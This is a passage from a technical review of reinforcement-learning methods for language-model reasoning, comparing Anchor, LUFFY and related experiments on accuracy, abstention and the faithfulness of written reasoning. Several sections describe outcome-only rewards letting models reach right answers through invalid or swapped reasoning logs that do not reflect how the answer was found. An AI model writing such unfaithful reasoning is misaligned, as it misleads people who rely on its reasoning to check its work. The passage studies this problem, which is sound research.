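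Clipping also slows the imitation down, by a limit that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have. With ε at 0.2, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.1% stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.12%, until the next batch of rollouts resets the ratio.

Liu and colleagues add that GRPO reduces exactly to supervised fine-tuning if the reference is the only member of the group, but this doesn't follow from the formula for the advantage. A single reward equals its own average and has a standard deviation of zero, so the advantage is 0/0. If the software adds a small constant to the denominator, the advantage becomes zero and the model would learn nothing from the reference. Getting fine-tuning requires setting the advantage to 1 by hand, and even then the match is exact only while w is still 1. The flaw doesn't affect the paper's runs, which used groups of six.

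#### Unfamiliar steps in LUFFY

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) had already combined outside solutions with a model's own attempts in LUFFY, a method described in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. Each group contains seven attempts by the model and one solution written by DeepSeek-R1. LUFFY and Anchor differ in how strongly they reinforce each token of the outside solution.

When a text comes from another source, the standard correction weights each token by the model's probability for it divided by the source's probability. Yan and colleagues set the source's probability to 1 for convenience, so the weight was just the model's own probability. Low-probability tokens had almost no effect, though they may belong to a step the model needs to learn. Training with this weight mostly reinforced reference tokens that were already likely, the model's rollouts became less varied, and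 its early gains levelled off. To counter this, they passed the weight through the function x/(x + 0.1), which increases the relative weight of unlikely tokens.

These are the resulting weights on the gradient of a token's log-probability, before multiplying by the advantage:

| Model's probability for the token | Anchor, first update | LUFFY, unadjusted | LUFFY, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
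| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Anchor divides by the model's own earlier probability, so it gives every token the same weight at first and relies on clipping to prevent large jumps.

LUFFY raised a 7B Qwen maths model's average score on six competition-style tests to 50.1, compared with 45.5 for training on the model's own rollouts and 48.2 for fine-tuning on the outside solutions first. On a hard set of problems, an 8B Llama model's reward fell to zero when it trained on its own rollouts, for lack of early success, but kept rising with LUFFY.

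But the outside solutions are less trustworthy than Anchor's, which come from the program that built the question. Yan and colleagues discarded solutions with wrong final answers but didn't check the steps in the rest, so the model could learn to imitate flawed reasoning that reached the right answer. The main experiments with LUFFY measured accuracy, response length and the variety of the model's output, so they don't show whether its written reasoning became more honest.

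### What Anchor did to answers and abstentions

Each cell below gives overall accuracy, with accuracy on unanswerable and then answerable questions in brackets where the comparison needs it:

| Dataset and training | Qwen-3-0.6B | Qwen-3-1.7B | Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLA, Anchor | 60.6% (98.3 / 22.9) | 99.3% (99.3 / 99.3) | 65.7% (91.9 / 39.4) |
| GraphLA, Easy-to-Hard alone | 50.0% | 97.1% | 94.1% |
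| GraphLA, both | 63.0% (96.6 / 29.3) | 99.2% (99.7 / 98.7) | 98.7% (99.7 / 97.6) |
| GraphLI, Anchor | 83.0% (79.3 / 86.5) | 86.0% (73.1 / 98.1) | 78.3% (79.3 / 77.4) |
| GraphLI, Easy-to-Hard alone | 87.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| GraphLI, both | 94.0% (92.4 / 95.5) | 92.3% (91.7 / 92.9) | 81.7% (62.8 / 99.4) |

Anchor beat plain GRPO in all six comparisons. On GraphLA, it stopped every model from answering "Unknown" to everything, including the 0.6B model, which still did so after Easy-to-Hard training. The 1.7B model trained with Anchor solved the task almost completely.

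The solutions alone don't explain this, because supplying them throughout training worked much better than fine-tuning on them before GRPO. This fits the table of advantages, since even after fine-tuning, a model trained with plain GRPO learns nothing from a group of five failures.

The paper's conclusion that Anchor "consistently outperformed baselines" is too strong. Easy-to-Hard training alone, which uses no worked solutions, did better than Anchor on GraphLI for every model, and on GraphLA by 28 percentage points for the 3B model. Anchor's advantage is that nobody has to find the right starting difficulty.

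#### Did abstention become more honest?

Adding reference solutions to training helped to some extent in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. On GraphLA, models that had called every question unanswerable began to answer some answerable ones correctly, while still recognising at least 92% of the unanswerable ones. On GraphLI, accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 50% to 79% for the 0.6B model and from 39% to 79% for the 3B model.

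The 1.7B model on GraphLI is the exception. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 73% to 98%, but its accuracy on unanswerable ones fell from 84% to 73%. If every error on the unanswerable questions was a false claim that the conclusion follows, the model made that error on 39 of 145 questions, up from 23 after plain GRPO.

When "Yes" and "No" are equally likely to be correct, a "No" from the Anchor model is right 97% of the time, compared with 76% for the plain GRPO model. A "Yes" is right 78% of the time, down from 82%. Overall accuracy improved, but false "Yes" answers, the unsupported conclusions that Liu and colleagues set out to prevent, became more common.

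Something similar happened when the 3B model was trained with both Easy-to-Hard and Anchor. It gave about 54 false "Yes" answers on GraphLI, up from about 25 with Easy-to-Hard alone, and overall accuracy dropped from 89% to 82%.

The test sets are small enough that some of these differences could be due to chance in the choice of questions. GraphLI has 300 test questions, so a score of 86% has a margin of error of about four points. Easy-to-Hard training beat Anchor there by 12, 14 and 32 questions for the three models, and only the last gap is clearly too big to be explained by chance. The 1.7B model's score on unanswerable questions fell by 16 out of 145, a little more than chance would usually produce.

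Liu and colleagues also report only one score per setting, with no repeated runs or error bars. Mendi and Bent's repeated runs showed how misleading a single run can be. Variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the jump from 50% to 99% on GraphLA, but it could explain a change of a few points in abstention.

During training on GraphLI, the size of Anchor's updates fell quickly, while the size of plain GRPO's updates stayed noisy, most of all for the 1.7B model. The paper interprets this as a sign of stable learning. It probably is, though updates also shrink when more groups contain only correct answers, because those groups give no training signal.

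#### The steps went unmeasured

Anchor's references contain valid steps, and the update makes the model more likely to write those steps. But all of these results are based only on final answers, so none of them measures step validity or faithfulness.

Step validity would have been easy to measure on GraphLA. The model is instructed to give one dish and its value in each step, and every price is available from the program that generated the question. One of the process rewards that Liu and colleagues tried and abandoned checked intermediate values against the true ones. Running the same check on the finished models would show how often a correct final price follows a correct chain. The 1.7B model probably calculates most of its answers, but it may not do so in the text.

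### Imitating a few solutions before outcome-only training

Yu and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they measured the written reasoning itself. They used the eight tasks, including mini sudoku and futoshiki, on which outcome-only training had left both CIR (how much the answer depends on the reasoning) and SR (how well the text stands without the question) near zero.

They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to solve examples step by step, as if teaching a student. Then they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions. The fine-tuning covered only the reasoning and left out the final answer, because they wanted to teach a way of working and not the answers themselves. Ordinary outcome-only training followed. The approximate results at the end were:

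| Solutions imitated | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose too, from about 30% without imitation to between 50% and 63% in the runs with more solutions. A 1.5B model also improved on both measures after imitating 8 or 64 solutions.

One task is to apply a series of operations to a small grid of numbers. After outcome-only training, the model just restated the operations. When it instead imitated 64 solutions before training on outcomes, it wrote out the grid after each operation.

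Two solutions are unlikely to teach a model to solve puzzles it couldn't solve before, so their effect suggests that the model could already write useful steps and only needed examples to start doing so. Once it did, both measures kept rising during outcome-only training, although they had fallen under the same kind of reward before. This agrees with the earlier finding that tasks with high initial scores tended to end with high scores. An outcome-only reward can preserve informative reasoning when the model starts with it, even if the reward often fails to produce such reasoning.

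Part of the gain may come from longer reasoning. Solutions written for a student are longer than a one-line plan, and in the 1.5B model, longer reasoning correlated with higher CIR (0.7) and higher SR (0.59). Neither CIR nor SR measures whether the steps are valid.

#### Why fine-tuning first helped here and not on GraphLA

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned on worked solutions before GRPO, with poor results. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because one team measured accuracy and abstention while the other also measured the reasoning. A model could write more informative reasoning and still get its answers wrong.

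The experiment by Yu and colleagues also produced more right answers to reward. They picked tasks that the starting model could sometimes solve and sampled eight varied rollouts per question. On GraphLA, the 3B model got only 7.7% of answerable questions right even after fine-tuning, so most of its groups of five rollouts would have contained no right price.

The option to abstain probably made things worse. Half of the GraphLA solutions end in "Unknown", which is much easier to imitate than a nine-step calculation. After fine-tuning alone, the 3B model recognised 99.7% of unanswerable questions but solved few of the others, so it seems to have learned to answer "Unknown" first. Yu and colleagues' model never imitated a final answer and had no such easy ending to learn.

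Anchor differs from both because it keeps a worked solution in every group until the end of training and reduces that solution's influence as the model's answers improve. Imitation before training changes where the model starts, and the reward then applies only to the model's own attempts. These experiments did not measure CIR or SR on a model trained with Anchor, so it remains open whether Anchor would have the same effect on the reasoning.

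### Copying the form without the meaning

A model that imitates worked solutions may learn to write text that looks like a solution without using it to find the answer. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such text as a record of thought, criticises the common assumption that correct or readable steps are closely tied to the answer that follows. In the best test of this objection, researchers trained models on solutions to the wrong problems.

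In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The written reasoning was a log of A\*, a standard search algorithm. Each entry records a cell that the algorithm has found or finished with, the distance travelled to reach it, and an estimate of the distance left. A program can replay the log and reject it at the first illegal move, such as one that enters a wall. The program also rejects a log if the path it implies differs from the path the model gives as its answer.

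They trained three kinds of model on the same 500,000 mazes. One saw only the correct paths. The second saw the correct log before each path. The third saw a log from a different maze, followed by the correct path for the maze in question. These are the shares of new mazes solved, with the share of those solutions that had a valid log in brackets:

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct logs | Swapped logs |
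|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (no loops) | Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% (97.7%) | 83.3% (0%) |
| Wilson (no loops) | Cave-like, unfamiliar | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% (0%) |
| Random walls, loops allowed | Same kind | not tested | 56.2% (81.1%) | 89.1% (0%) |
| Random walls, loops allowed | Cave-like, unfamiliar | not tested | 62.1% (85.2%) | 95.4% (0%) |

Writing a log helped a great deal. Models trained on logs swapped in from other mazes usually did as well as models trained on correct logs, and sometimes did much better.

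Mixing the two kinds of log was worse than using either alone. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when some logs were swapped and recovered once nearly all were. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. This may be because a model can learn to rely on logs that are always right, or to ignore the content of logs that are always wrong, but has trouble when it can't distinguish the two as it writes them.

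#### What outcome-only training did to valid logs

The same models were then trained with GRPO on 10,000 more mazes, which directly tests how a final-answer reward affects reasoning that starts out mostly valid.

The model trained on correct logs of Wilson mazes improved from 80% to 90% accuracy on such mazes, and the share of its solutions with valid logs stayed near 98%. The model trained on mazes with random walls improved from 56% to 89% accuracy, but the share of its solutions with valid logs fell from 81% to 43%. The share of all mazes that this model solved with a valid log also fell, from about 46% to 39%, so new solutions with invalid logs don't fully explain the decline.

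The shape of the mazes may explain the difference. A Wilson maze has only one route between two cells, but a maze with loops can have many, and the experiment accepted any legal path to the goal. Invalid reasoning therefore has more ways to reach a right answer in a maze with loops, and this is when a final-answer reward does the least to encourage valid steps. The two models also started with different levels of accuracy and validity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of maze shape.

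The models trained on swapped logs improved further, to 99.5% on Wilson mazes, but still never wrote a valid log. Their invalid logs earned as much reward as valid ones would have, and GRPO had no valid logs to reinforce.

#### How far the objection reaches

These results show that when imitating solutions raises a model's accuracy, the model isn't necessarily using what the solutions say. Anchor's evidence is entirely about accuracy, so it doesn't show that the model uses them in this way.

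Models trained on correct logs nearly always wrote valid ones on familiar Wilson mazes, while models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log. This difference matters to anyone who wants to check the reasoning, though it may not matter to someone who wants only right answers. Even training on correct logs didn't ensure valid ones on harder mazes. In a separate run with fewer training mazes, the share of right answers with valid logs fell from 88% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 52% on the hardest ones.

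Unlike the Qwen models that Liu and colleagues trained, the models in the main experiment had no prior knowledge of language. However, Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in the same three ways and report largely consistent results, which weakens any reply based on this difference.

The form of the answer is a better reason for caution. A model can work out a path through a maze while writing the answer, as it can with a sudoku grid, whatever the log contains. On GraphLA, a model that has written 15 prices from a different question has little room left to solve nine equations, so swapped references would probably help it less. Mendi and Bent also replaced written reasoning with filler and found that its content matters in at least some tasks.

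The gains that Yu and colleagues found are better evidence than accuracy, but their measures could miss this kind of copying. A log for another maze would get an SR of 1 if it clearly led a reader to that maze's path, with or without the question. CIR could also be high even if the model doesn't use the log's content, because a model that always writes a full log before answering may answer badly after half of one. In their printed example, however, the model transforms the grid it was given, which is evidence against this kind of copying.

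Swapping the references in Anchor would test whether the content of the solutions matters for deduction. Each GraphLA question would keep its correct final answer but get the worked prices from another question, and the results could be compared with ordinary Anchor on accuracy and the share of correct intermediate prices. If the swapped version became just as accurate, the gains would come from having a rewarded example in every group. If it fell behind, the content of the solutions would contribute to the gains, and replacing a price in the middle of the model's own reasoning would then show whether its answer follows the change.
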